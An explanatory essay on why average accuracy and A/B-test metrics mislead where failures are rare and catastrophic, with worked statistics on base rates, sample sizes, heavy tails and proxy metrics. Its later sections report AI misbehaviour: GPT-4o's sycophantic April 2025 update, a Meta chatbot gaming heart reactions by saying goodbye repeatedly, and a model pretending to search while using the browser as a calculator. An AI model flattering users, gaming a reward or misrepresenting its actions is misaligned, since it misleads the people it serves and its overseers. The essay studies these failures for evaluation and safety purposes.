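# Why average accuracy metrics from consumer technology mislead where failures are rare and catastrophic

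## How consumer products are evaluated, and when that works

Companies that run advertising, streaming and shopping services constantly change their software and keep or drop each change based on what users do. They usually judge this by an aggregate metric, a single number that summarises performance over many cases. Most often it is an average, such as the share of ads that people click or the typical gap between a predicted film rating and the real one. Developers now quote the same kind of number for systems that read medical scans, steer cars and pick out military targets, where a single error can kill. Whether an average should be relied on there depends on a few conditions, which consumer products mostly meet.

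### Three habits of measurement

Engineers usually test a new model offline first, on stored records of what people did. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could cut the error of its film-rating predictions by 10%. The contest scored entries by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an account of the contest, gives the simplest example, in which the system predicts three stars for a film that the viewer gave four, an error of one. Four predictions that each miss by one star also score 1. So do three perfect predictions and one that misses by two stars, since √(4/4) = 1. Squaring gives big misses more weight, but one bad mistake and four mild ones can still produce the same score.

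Advertising systems predict clicks instead of stars, and their engineers tend to use AUC, the chance that the system scores a random positive case (here, an ad that someone clicked) above a random negative one. Every pair of one clicked and one ignored ad counts equally, so with three clicked ads and four ignored ones, a model that orders eleven of the twelve pairs correctly has an AUC of 0.92. *CS3* (2026), a paper on recommendation models, treats AUC as a standard metric for click prediction, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

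When a model scores well offline, the company tries it on live users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the average outcomes. The mean difference between the versions is the average treatment effect. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a typical test, in which engineers tried a new ad-ranking model for seven days, with 6% of the traffic in each group. Clicks rose by 2.96%, and the value of conversions (the purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for) rose by 4.65%. A reverse test a month after launch confirmed the gains. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, found that services with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months.

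The third habit is to compare proxy metrics, which are easily measured quantities used in place of the outcome one cares about. Netflix earns monthly fees, so it wants members to stay, but most stay anyway and retention hardly changes. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company found viewing time to be strongly correlated with retention and therefore compares viewing time as well as cancellations. Tencent's engineers did much the same with a new video recommender, for which *TGR* (2026) lists gains of 3.57% in click rate, 1.29% in watch time and 1.93% in activity over three days.

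None of these numbers perfectly predicts the next. Netflix never put the prize-winning model into production because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort, according to a company blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt add that offline results predict A/B results less well than they would like. Short tests predict longer-term results better. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. They also record exceptions, such as when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

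### Why an average is enough for a film recommendation

A company can tolerate a process that is wrong 5% of the time if the errors have minor consequences. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) distinguished applications by consequence and scale. The first group included medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where predictions feed decisions that can change a person's life. Varshney argued that minimising average error is sufficient for uses such as choosing a web portal's top news story or deciding how far to compress streaming video, because mistakes do no serious harm and engineers can check performance on millions or billions of clicks.

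This works because consumer errors are minor, reversible and frequent. A typical Netflix member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing, so a poor set of suggestions wastes about a minute and perhaps an evening. The member can pick something else tomorrow, and the company can restore the old version. Frequent errors also make the measurement precise. If 1% of a million ad displays draw a click, the standard error of the measured rate (the usual size of chance variation) is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000,000), or about 0.01 percentage points.

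Errors also do roughly equal harm, so the number of errors can stand for the total harm. If each error does harm *c*, then *N* cases with an error rate *e* do total harm *N* × *e* × *c*, and the version with the lower *e* does less harm whatever the value of *c*. Finally, errors are largely independent. One person's dull film does not cause the next person's, so mistakes are spread across millions of sessions and average out.

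Consumer products meet these conditions only roughly. Andrew Ng, in *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, points out that people forgive a search engine for a mediocre answer to "apple pie recipe" but not for failing to find YouTube when they type "youtube". Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, conclude that when a spam filter blocks an important email or an ad system shows someone worse-paid jobs, the harm is too delayed and hypothetical to count as a safety issue. That seems fair for the email but is harder to accept for job ads shown to millions of people. A system that ranks job openings may need a different evaluation from one that ranks films, even if the two share most of their code.

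### Where the conditions fail

In a rare-catastrophe setting, most errors are harmless, but a few that seldom appear in testing cause severe and irreversible harm. Medicine, driving and military targeting all include such settings, and none of the properties that protect the film recommender hold in them.

A missed tumour or an unseen pedestrian can lead to a death. A hospital can withdraw faulty software, but this doesn't help the patient whose cancer it missed. The worst errors are also too rare to measure. A failure that occurs on average once in a million cases has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of a million cases.

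Errors also differ greatly in severity. Average accuracy counts braking slightly early and failing to brake for a child as one error each. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) traces part of the problem to training, where standard loss functions, the formulas that score a model's mistakes, give every example equal weight. Safety engineers typically define risk as exposure times severity. Frequency in the data captures exposure, but severity has to be added separately, for instance through extra weights.

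Failures in copies of the same system are not independent, because the copies share flaws. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a fatal collision in which a car in autopilot mode did not brake for a tall white truck under a bright sky. Every car running the same software presumably had the same weakness, so a change in traffic or weather could expose it in many cars at once.

Varshney also argues that the case for averages rests on laws of large numbers, by which the observed average error approaches the true one as cases accumulate. A clinic that uses a model on a handful of patients never has enough cases for this to happen, and Varshney would look at the maximum error there more than the mean. The guarantee also assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use, which is often uncertain in such settings.

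A tail failure is one that is rare, severe, or both, and so barely changes the average. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) calls a model unsafe if it has a low mean error but a heavy upper tail of losses, meaning that very large losses occur more often than the mean would suggest.

### The system that never raises an alarm

If 10 of 10,000 cases are dangerous, the base rate (the share of cases in which the condition or target is present) is 0.1%. A system that can raise an alarm has four possible results on each case.

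| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correctly left alone |

Accuracy is the share of cases that fall into the two correct cells. A system that does nothing is right about all 9,990 harmless cases and wrong about the 10 dangerous ones, so its accuracy is 99.9%.

The example is realistic. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) note in *Do You See What I See?*, a Center for Democracy & Technology report on automated content moderation, that terrorist propaganda can be such a small share of what people post that a filter could label every upload "not extreme" and be accurate at least 99.9% of the time. They recommend precision and recall instead of accuracy. Both measures appear below under other names.

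- **Sensitivity** (recall) is the share of real positives that the system catches.
- **Specificity** is the share of real negatives that it correctly leaves alone.
- **Positive predictive value** (precision) is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Compare the silent system with a detector that catches 9 of the 10 dangers and raises 100 false alarms.

| | Never raises an alarm | Detector |
|---|---|---|
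| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 99.0% |
| Positive predictive value | undefined (no alarms) | 8.3% |
| Expected loss per case | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Accuracy ranks the useless system first. Sensitivity shows that it is useless, and so would AUC, because a system that gives every case the same score can do no better than 0.5. However, only 9 of the detector's 109 alarms are correct. Such a low share of correct alarms is common when base rates are low, and it matters a great deal when responding to an alarm is itself dangerous.

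The bottom row accounts for the severity of errors by giving the expected loss, which is the probability of each outcome times its loss, summed over the outcomes. Suppose a miss has a loss of 1,000 units and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The silent system misses 10 cases in 10,000, so its expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.00 per case. The detector's is 0.0001 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.11. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, but the detector has the lower expected loss whenever a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Expected loss is still an average. It corrects the weight given to each outcome, but someone still has to estimate the probability of outcomes that testing seldom produces.

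### What a single score leaves out

The silent system is easy to catch when someone reports all four cells of the confusion matrix, but often nobody does. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues criticized reporting across the whole field of AI in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023). They argued that aggregate metrics make it hard to predict how a system will behave in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely release the case-by-case results that would let others find out.

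Burnell and colleagues' main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They point out that testing it only on light-skinned faces would raise its accuracy score without any change to the system. The people who assemble a test set therefore influence the score, whether or not they realize it. In a test containing only darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, accuracy would be 82% if half the faces were darker-skinned women and 97.5% if one in twenty were.

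They also describe a breast-cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had caught. Its developers could not easily explain these misses. A hospital that saw only the overall comparison might replace its radiologists with the software, even though the individual errors are a good reason to keep both.

Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break results down by features likely to affect performance, design benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that vary those features systematically, and publish the result and details of every test case. They acknowledged that labelling cases takes labour, that small slices of data can show spurious patterns, and that privacy sometimes prevents release. They also cited a 2018 analysis, which found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Because of its age,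 it is weak evidence of current practice.

Newer evidence on detailed reporting is mixed. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format and public repository covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with an optional file for case-by-case results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduced another archive, with more than 10.7 million individual responses, but it argues for such releases because evaluators still routinely discard this data after computing averages. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found two benchmarks, HAL and Terminal-Bench, that publish results for every task, and notes that most do not.

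Basic documentation is also often incomplete. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so there was no second measurement to compare. These omissions can matter. Batzner and colleagues cite a language model that scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same exam-style benchmark, depending on the testing software used. These audits mostly cover language models, and practice in medical devices or vehicles may be better or worse.

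### Questions to ask about a headline number

Anyone who receives a single figure for a system whose rare errors can kill should put these questions to the people who produced it:

- How many severe failures would the test have been likely to show, given its size and length?
- Does the number measure the harm itself, or a proxy such as clicks, approval or cost?
- What is the base rate in real use, what share of alarms are correct, and how would a system that never raised an alarm have scored?
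- Which groups and conditions did the test include, and how did the system do on the worst of them?
- If testers saw no catastrophe, how high could the true rate still be?
- How much worse is a miss than a false alarm, and who decided?
- Did anyone go looking for the worst failures, or did they only count the ones that turned up?

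## What an A/B test can detect about rare harm

An A/B test measures the effect of a change, which an offline accuracy score cannot do. It can detect a rare harm, just as it can detect a rise in clicks, if someone records the harm and enough cases occur before the test ends. For the most serious harms, getting enough cases can take millions of users.

### How the test reaches a decision

An A/B test randomly assigns users to a control group, which keeps the current version, or a treatment group, which gets the new one. At the start, the groups differ only by chance in age, habits, health and everything else, so any later difference in their outcomes is due to chance or the new version. The company estimates the average treatment effect by subtracting the control group's average outcome from the treatment group's.

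To judge whether chance could explain the difference, analysts divide it by its standard error, √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s² is the variance of the outcome within a group, a measure of how widely users differ, and n is the number of users in the group. They usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If a change had no effect, the difference would still exceed that threshold by chance in 5% of tests.

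Suppose each group has a million users, and 1.00% of the control group and 1.05% of the treatment group click on an ad. The difference is 0.05 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.014, so the increase is statistically significant at 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the company launches the change. Now suppose the change also doubled cases of a serious harm, from 10 in the control group to 20 in the treatment group. The standard error of that difference is about √(10 + 20), or 5.5 cases, so the increase is only 1.8 standard errors from zero and would not be statistically significant.

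### How many users a rare harm requires

Analysts plan for this problem by calculating statistical power, the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = 2 p̄ (1 − p̄) (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, δ is the difference to detect and p̄ is the average of the two proportions. For 5% significance z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85.

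If a harm rises from 1 to 2 per 100,000 users, δ is 0.00001 and p̄ is 0.000015. The formula gives 2 × 0.000015 × 7.85 / 0.00001², or about 2.4 million users in each group. A test of that size still has a one-in-five chance of missing the doubling. The same formula gives the other figures below.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 |
| Harm | 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 2.4 million |
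| Harm | 1 to 1.5 per 100,000 | 7.8 million |
| Harm | 1 to 1.1 per 100,000 | 165 million |
| Harm | 1 to 2 per million | 24 million |
| Harm | 1 to 2 per 10 million | 235 million |

To detect a doubling in the rate of a harm, an A/B test needs about 24 cases in the control group and 47 in the treatment group, however rare the harm is. The rarer the harm, the more users the test needs to reach those counts. A test with no cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and the section on driverless cars shows how high the true rate could still be.

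The formula uses the rate of harm over the test period. If a harm strikes 1 in 100,000 users a year, the rate over a two-week test is about a twenty-sixth of that, and detecting a doubling in harm would take about 61 million users in each group.

Finally, the formula assumes independent observations, but repeated visits by one person are not independent. In a small worked example, Zhou and colleagues calculated a required sample of 1,440 sessions with the standard formula, but nearly 4,000 after allowing for several sessions per user. One test needed four weeks instead of the one week calculated with the standard formula. Readers should check whether a large sample size in a report counts people or sessions.

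### Extreme values and the corrections for them

Outcomes such as spending are harder to measure than clicks because they are often heavy-tailed, meaning a few users have values far above everyone else's. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so these users can account for most of it and inflate the standard error.

Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, examined an older sample of two weeks' spending at eBay. Of the customers who bought anything, 89% spent less than $200. The top 1% spent from $1,250 to a couple of hundred thousand dollars and accounted for 28% of the total. In a group of two million users, one customer who spends $200,000 raises the average by 10 cents. Wang and Burke simulated a thousand A/A tests, in which two groups of two million users each get the same version. The results varied so much that a real test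 of that size could detect a rise in average spending only if it was at least 7.5%, and few changes at eBay have that large an effect.

The simplest remedy is winsorization, or capping, which replaces every value above a limit with the limit. It made eBay's estimates much more stable, but Wang and Burke point out that the extreme values are genuine. After capping, a customer who spent over a million dollars may count the same as one who spent a thousand. Capping can also create false results. When Wang and Burke capped each group at its own 99th percentile, 79 of 500 A/A tests came out significant, where about 50 were expected. With one shared limit, 46 did. They came to prefer Huber regression, which reduces the influence of extreme values without making them all equal.

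Trimming goes further and drops a fixed share of users from each end. Charette and Boudreault (2025), in *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests*, tested it at Shopify on simulated experiments with 100,000 users per group. In the most realistic version, 90% of users spent nothing, and the change raised average spending by 0.25 from a base of 5. The standard test detected this in fewer than 4% of runs. Trimming 1% from each end raised the detection rate to about 29%, but the trimmed effect was only 0.024, less than a tenth of the real one. Charette and Boudreault warn that the result applies to a narrower population and that a company could adopt a change that does nothing for its most valuable customers. They still think trimming is usually worthwhile, because the alternative is often "learning nothing at all".

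Trimming extreme values is useless for measuring a rare yes-or-no harm, though it can be reasonable for revenue. If 2 in 100,000 users come to harm, dropping even the top 0.1% of values removes every case.

Post-stratification keeps every user but sorts them into groups, estimates the effect in each group and averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the population. Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification*, used it on purchases of virtual gifts at the social media company ShareChat, where the top 0.01% of users dominated the variance. They sorted users by past spending and also adjusted for it within each group, which cut the variance by more than 99%. With a tenth of the traffic, the smallest detectable effect fell from about 136% of the mean to about 10%.

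In theory this leaves the overall average unchanged, since every group keeps its proper share. But Pokharna and colleagues say their metric gives heavy spenders less weight and is relatively insensitive to effects that fall only on them. They advise against using it for features aimed at those users, show teams the unadjusted metric alongside it, and require longer tests before high-risk launches.

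Whether such corrections are safe depends on what causes the extreme values. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *STATE*, used a statistical model that allows for occasional extreme values and gives them less weight. On data from Meituan, a Chinese food delivery platform, it cut the variance of orders per user by 70.5% and of spending per user by 80.7%. They assume that the change being tested doesn't affect the extreme cases, such as a customer who buys dinner for a group of friends. That is plausible for takeaway orders, but it would be wrong for a compulsive gambler whose losses the new version had caused. The tests on Meituan's data could not have revealed such a mistake, because they were A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version.

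### An average gain with severe harm to a few

Suppose everyone uses an app for one hour a day. A new version makes no difference to 99.9% of users, but the other 0.1% start using it for 15 hours a day. Average use becomes 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 15 = 1.014 hours. A company that treats use as a sign of success sees a 1.4% gain and launches the new version. If the app has 100 million users, 100,000 of them now spend nearly all their waking hours on it.

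The 99th percentile is one hour, so capping use there makes the average one hour in both groups and removes the effect. Use varies more in real data, so the limit would be higher and part of the rise would remain. With a five-hour limit, the capped average would rise by 0.4%, which would look like a small success.

An A/B test would easily reveal the problem if someone thought to count the users who spend more than 12 hours a day on the app. Their share rises from zero to 0.1%, and by the formula above, a test with fewer than 8,000 users in each group has an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

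As a more general warning signal, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues added the Atkinson index, a measure of income inequality, to LinkedIn's A/B tests (*Fairness through Experimentation*, 2020). The index is zero when all users have the same value and rises as values become more unequal. An increase of 0.01 means that a decision-maker with a stated aversion to inequality would give up 1% of the total to avoid it. After a year and thousands of experiments, the researchers concluded that changes with no average effect often still affected some users.

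In the app example, the index would rise from zero to about 0.008 at a moderate level of aversion (ε = 0.5 in the index's formula), which could prompt someone to look more closely. However, the index counts extra use as an unevenly shared benefit, so the 1.4% gain still outweighs the 0.8% penalty. The index can show that an effect is uneven, but not that 15 hours a day is bad for people.

Gains and losses can also cancel out in the average. An A/B test never shows how the same person would have fared with the other version. If half the users in each group click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half of all users from clicking and led the other half to start. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that even unlimited data from a randomised test usually cannot determine how many people a change made worse off, and derives the narrowest range for that number that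 the data allow.

If the outcome is yes-or-no and nothing else is known about users, the share made worse off by the new version can be no larger than the share who do well under the old version or the share who do badly under the new one, whichever is smaller. If good outcomes rise from 90% to 92%, for example, up to 8% of users could be worse off while 10% are better off. Data on users' characteristics can narrow the range. In *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), Kallus studied a hypothetical change to job-search counselling in France and found that it would have a small average benefit but a negative effect on a substantial part of the population.

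The same bound is much tighter when the measured outcome is a rare harm. If 2 in 100,000 people die under the new version, it can have caused at most 2 deaths per 100,000 people. This is a good reason to count severe outcomes directly instead of inferring them from a common outcome, such as whether users stay.

### Harm that appears after the test

The analysis of 200 Netflix experiments suggested that early A/B test results for ordinary business metrics usually last. The industry experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that effects seldom change direction and that publications exaggerate the problem because reversals are interesting to read about. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

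The known exceptions tend to involve quality. Facebook removed several quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month this group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users at first put more effort into refining their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The size of an effect can also change over time even when its direction stays the same. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

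This evidence covers activity and revenue, so it reveals little about harms such as debt or depression, which can take months to develop and which a company may never record. A test that ends before a harm develops will miss it, however many users take part. A short test can also favour a change that people like but that serves them badly, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, described in the next section.

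Metrics that count only active users can also miss harm to people who leave. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes how clicks per active user can rise while total engagement falls. If 1,000 users make 10 clicks each, and after a change drives away 100 of them the remaining 900 make 11 each, clicks per active user rise 10% but total clicks fall from 10,000 to 9,900. The users a change hurts most may be the first to quit, so a test for harm should keep counting everyone originally assigned to each group.

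### What A/B tests do well

Despite these limits, a randomised test can show whether a new version caused harm, which complaints and accident reports cannot. If 20 users of the new version come to harm, only a comparison group shows whether it would have happened anyway. A/B tests also find problems that offline tests miss. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch, and Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* notes that no offline evaluation had flagged the problems behind those rollbacks.

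Random assignment gives a fair comparison only if each person's outcome depends only on the version that person was assigned. On a social network, harm can spread from the treatment group to the control group, which makes the new version look safer than it is. In driving, the victim may be a pedestrian who was never a user, so the test also has to record injuries to non-users.

Guardrail metrics are the best answer to the complaint that companies measure only what they want to increase. A guardrail limits how much a metric may worsen, and a change that exceeds the limit should not launch. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain the rules behind Spotify's launch recommendations. In one example, a team tries to increase how many minutes of music people play. The team uses podcast minutes as a guardrail and also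 watches the share of users whose app crashes.

Either a deterioration test or a non-inferiority test can enforce such limits. A deterioration test blocks a change only if the data show that things got worse, so with too few users it lets harmful changes through. A non-inferiority test blocks a change unless the data show that any worsening is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, so with too few users it also blocks harmless changes. The non-inferiority test is the safer choice for a rare and serious harm.

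A non-inferiority test can be practical even for rare harm. If the harm affects 1 in 100,000 users and the margin is one extra case per 100,000, the test needs about 1.2 million users in each group to pass a harmless change 80% of the time, at a one-sided 5% level. Each added guardrail makes a harmless change less likely to pass. With five independent guardrails at 80% power each, it will pass them all only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore recommend more power for each test, but show that the significance level doesn't need to be corrected for the number of guardrails.

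Spotify's rollback rate suggests that guardrails catch a lot, but it is not a count of harmful changes. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) attributes the rollbacks to guardrails, but the 42% also includes features that failed to improve their target or did too little to justify the added complexity. Spotify also sells the testing platform that the article promotes. Rydberg treats a worsening guardrail as a reason to investigate and leaves the decision to people. That may suit a drop in podcast listening, but a guardrail against deaths should block the launch by default.

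Even Spotify often lacks the data to reach a conclusion. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 64% of the company's experiments were informative, counting a neutral result only if the test had enough power on every metric. The rest ended early, had technical faults or had too little data.

The other advantage of large platforms is size, since they have far more users to test on than a hospital or a maker of driverless cars. Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?* reports 750 million users and more than 10,000 experiments a year. The test for a harm that doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000 needs 4.7 million people in all, which is far more than almost any clinical trial enrols but less than 1% of Spotify's users. Experiments do compete for those users. In one year, more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments on Spotify's mobile home screen alone, and the company says it constantly struggles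 to test more ideas with higher precision.

If the new version doubles the harm, the 4.7-million-person test will harm about 24 more people, on average, than if everyone had kept the old version. Sequential testing, which checks the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is clear, can reduce that number but not to zero. This is acceptable when the harm is an app crash, but when it is a death, evaluators need to find the failure before the system reaches the public.

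## When clicks, approval or cost stand in for the real goal

A large, fair A/B test can still favour the worse version if it measures the wrong outcome. Companies seldom find out whether a chatbot's advice was sound, so they count clicks, thumbs-up ratings or return visits, which they can collect within days. Most of these proxies rise and fall with the real goal in ordinary cases, but they are most likely to be wrong at the highest scores, and developers choose the versions that score highest.

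### Why the top scorers disappoint

The simplest model treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error, P = G + E. Suppose G and E are independent, bell-shaped and average zero. Among versions of a product with proxy score p, the average true value is then

p × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_E²)

where σ_G² and σ_E² are the variances of the true value and the error. If the two variances are equal, half of any high score is error. With both variances set to 1, a company that keeps the top 1% of versions sees an average score of 3.8 and gets an average true value of 1.9. This is still much better than choosing at random, which would give 0.

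Other kinds of error do far more damage, even when the correlation between proxy and goal is about the same.

| Error in the proxy | Correlation with the goal | Average score of the top 1% | Average true value of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped error in every version | 0.71 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 1% of versions score 10 points too high, the rest are exact | 0.71 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1% of versions are 3 points worse than usual but score 5 points higher, the rest are exact | 0.73 | 5.0 | −2.6 |

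In the third case, a company that keeps the better-scoring half of its versions does well, with an average true value of about 0.7. But if it keeps only the top 1%, nearly all of those versions are harmful. People often call this Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, recorded a mild version of this problem at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a message, and do so about 0.1% of the time. Hearts looked like a reasonable proxy for satisfaction. When the share of messages with hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, and across ten earlier chatbots its average score had a correlation of 0.95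 with the hearts users actually gave.

They then trained two new chatbots to score well on it, one with a moderate weight on hearts and one with a heavy weight, and tested both on live users. Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively, so an A/B test that counted only hearts would have favoured the heavily weighted chatbot. But helpfulness, as scored by a separate model trained on expert judgements, fell by 4% and 16%. People tend to leave a heart as they sign off, and the chatbots began to say goodbye too often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the heavily weighted chatbot sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who had not finished.

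### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake on a much larger scale with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update passed the company's checks and why the company had to withdraw it within days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to write the kind of responses that score well. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The new model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

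Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Some of the experts who test each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but by OpenAI's account they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees gave a different account to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss the model's sycophancy.

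OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers and completed the launch on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

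The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Its most important promise was to let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Without that rule, the company can launch a model on the strength of good average results despite correct warnings from testers.

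In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert raised the possibility that the new model was a better assistant in most conversations and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test measured the average correctly, but the average was the wrong basis for the decision.

Rolling back the update did not fully solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, including the one the company had restored. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases span a longer period than the few days in April and have no comparison group.

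### What OpenAI has since measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. These figures count people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without a chatbot, so they do not measure how much harm ChatGPT does.

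OpenAI warns that small changes in how it detects such rare conversations can greatly change the estimates, so it also tests models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. In more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, an automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models might depend on who graded them.

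The company has also tried to forecast bad behaviour before a launch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations and replaced the old model's last reply with one from the new model. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from difficult prompts.

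The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for its habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of 100,000 cases and later found it in 35.2. Their forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The method also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

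### Whether A/B tests reward keeping users or helping them

The GPT-4o episode strengthened the broader argument that when a company keeps only the chatbot changes that bring users back, those changes accumulate whether or not they improve the answers. Better answers bring users back, but so might flattery, a question at the end of every reply or a reluctance to admit ignorance, and these are easier to produce.

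Companies that make social chatbots openly optimise them for engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, filtered out replies that a model predicted would be less engaging. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. At Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, selected some training examples by the predicted chance that the user would write back within ten minutes. Seven of the eight models they launched raised engagement in week-long tests, and the best raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a live chatbot's instructions. New versions must first pass a clinical review, and the system then promotes them based on how many users return the next day.

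The April update offers some evidence that flattery itself brings people back. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users who received it in an A/B test were more likely to return daily. The update also changed other things, including the use of memory, so flattery may not be the whole reason.

The case is weaker for general assistants. Lambert talked to people who train chatbot behaviour at several companies and reported that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". An A/B test alone also has little influence on a model because it yields one decision per update, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the model over a great many scored responses. GPT-4o's sycophancy probably came from training, and the A/B test failed to stop it. Not all proxies encourage longer conversations, either. Meta's chatbots trained to attract heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up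 questions as the original and tended to end conversations early.

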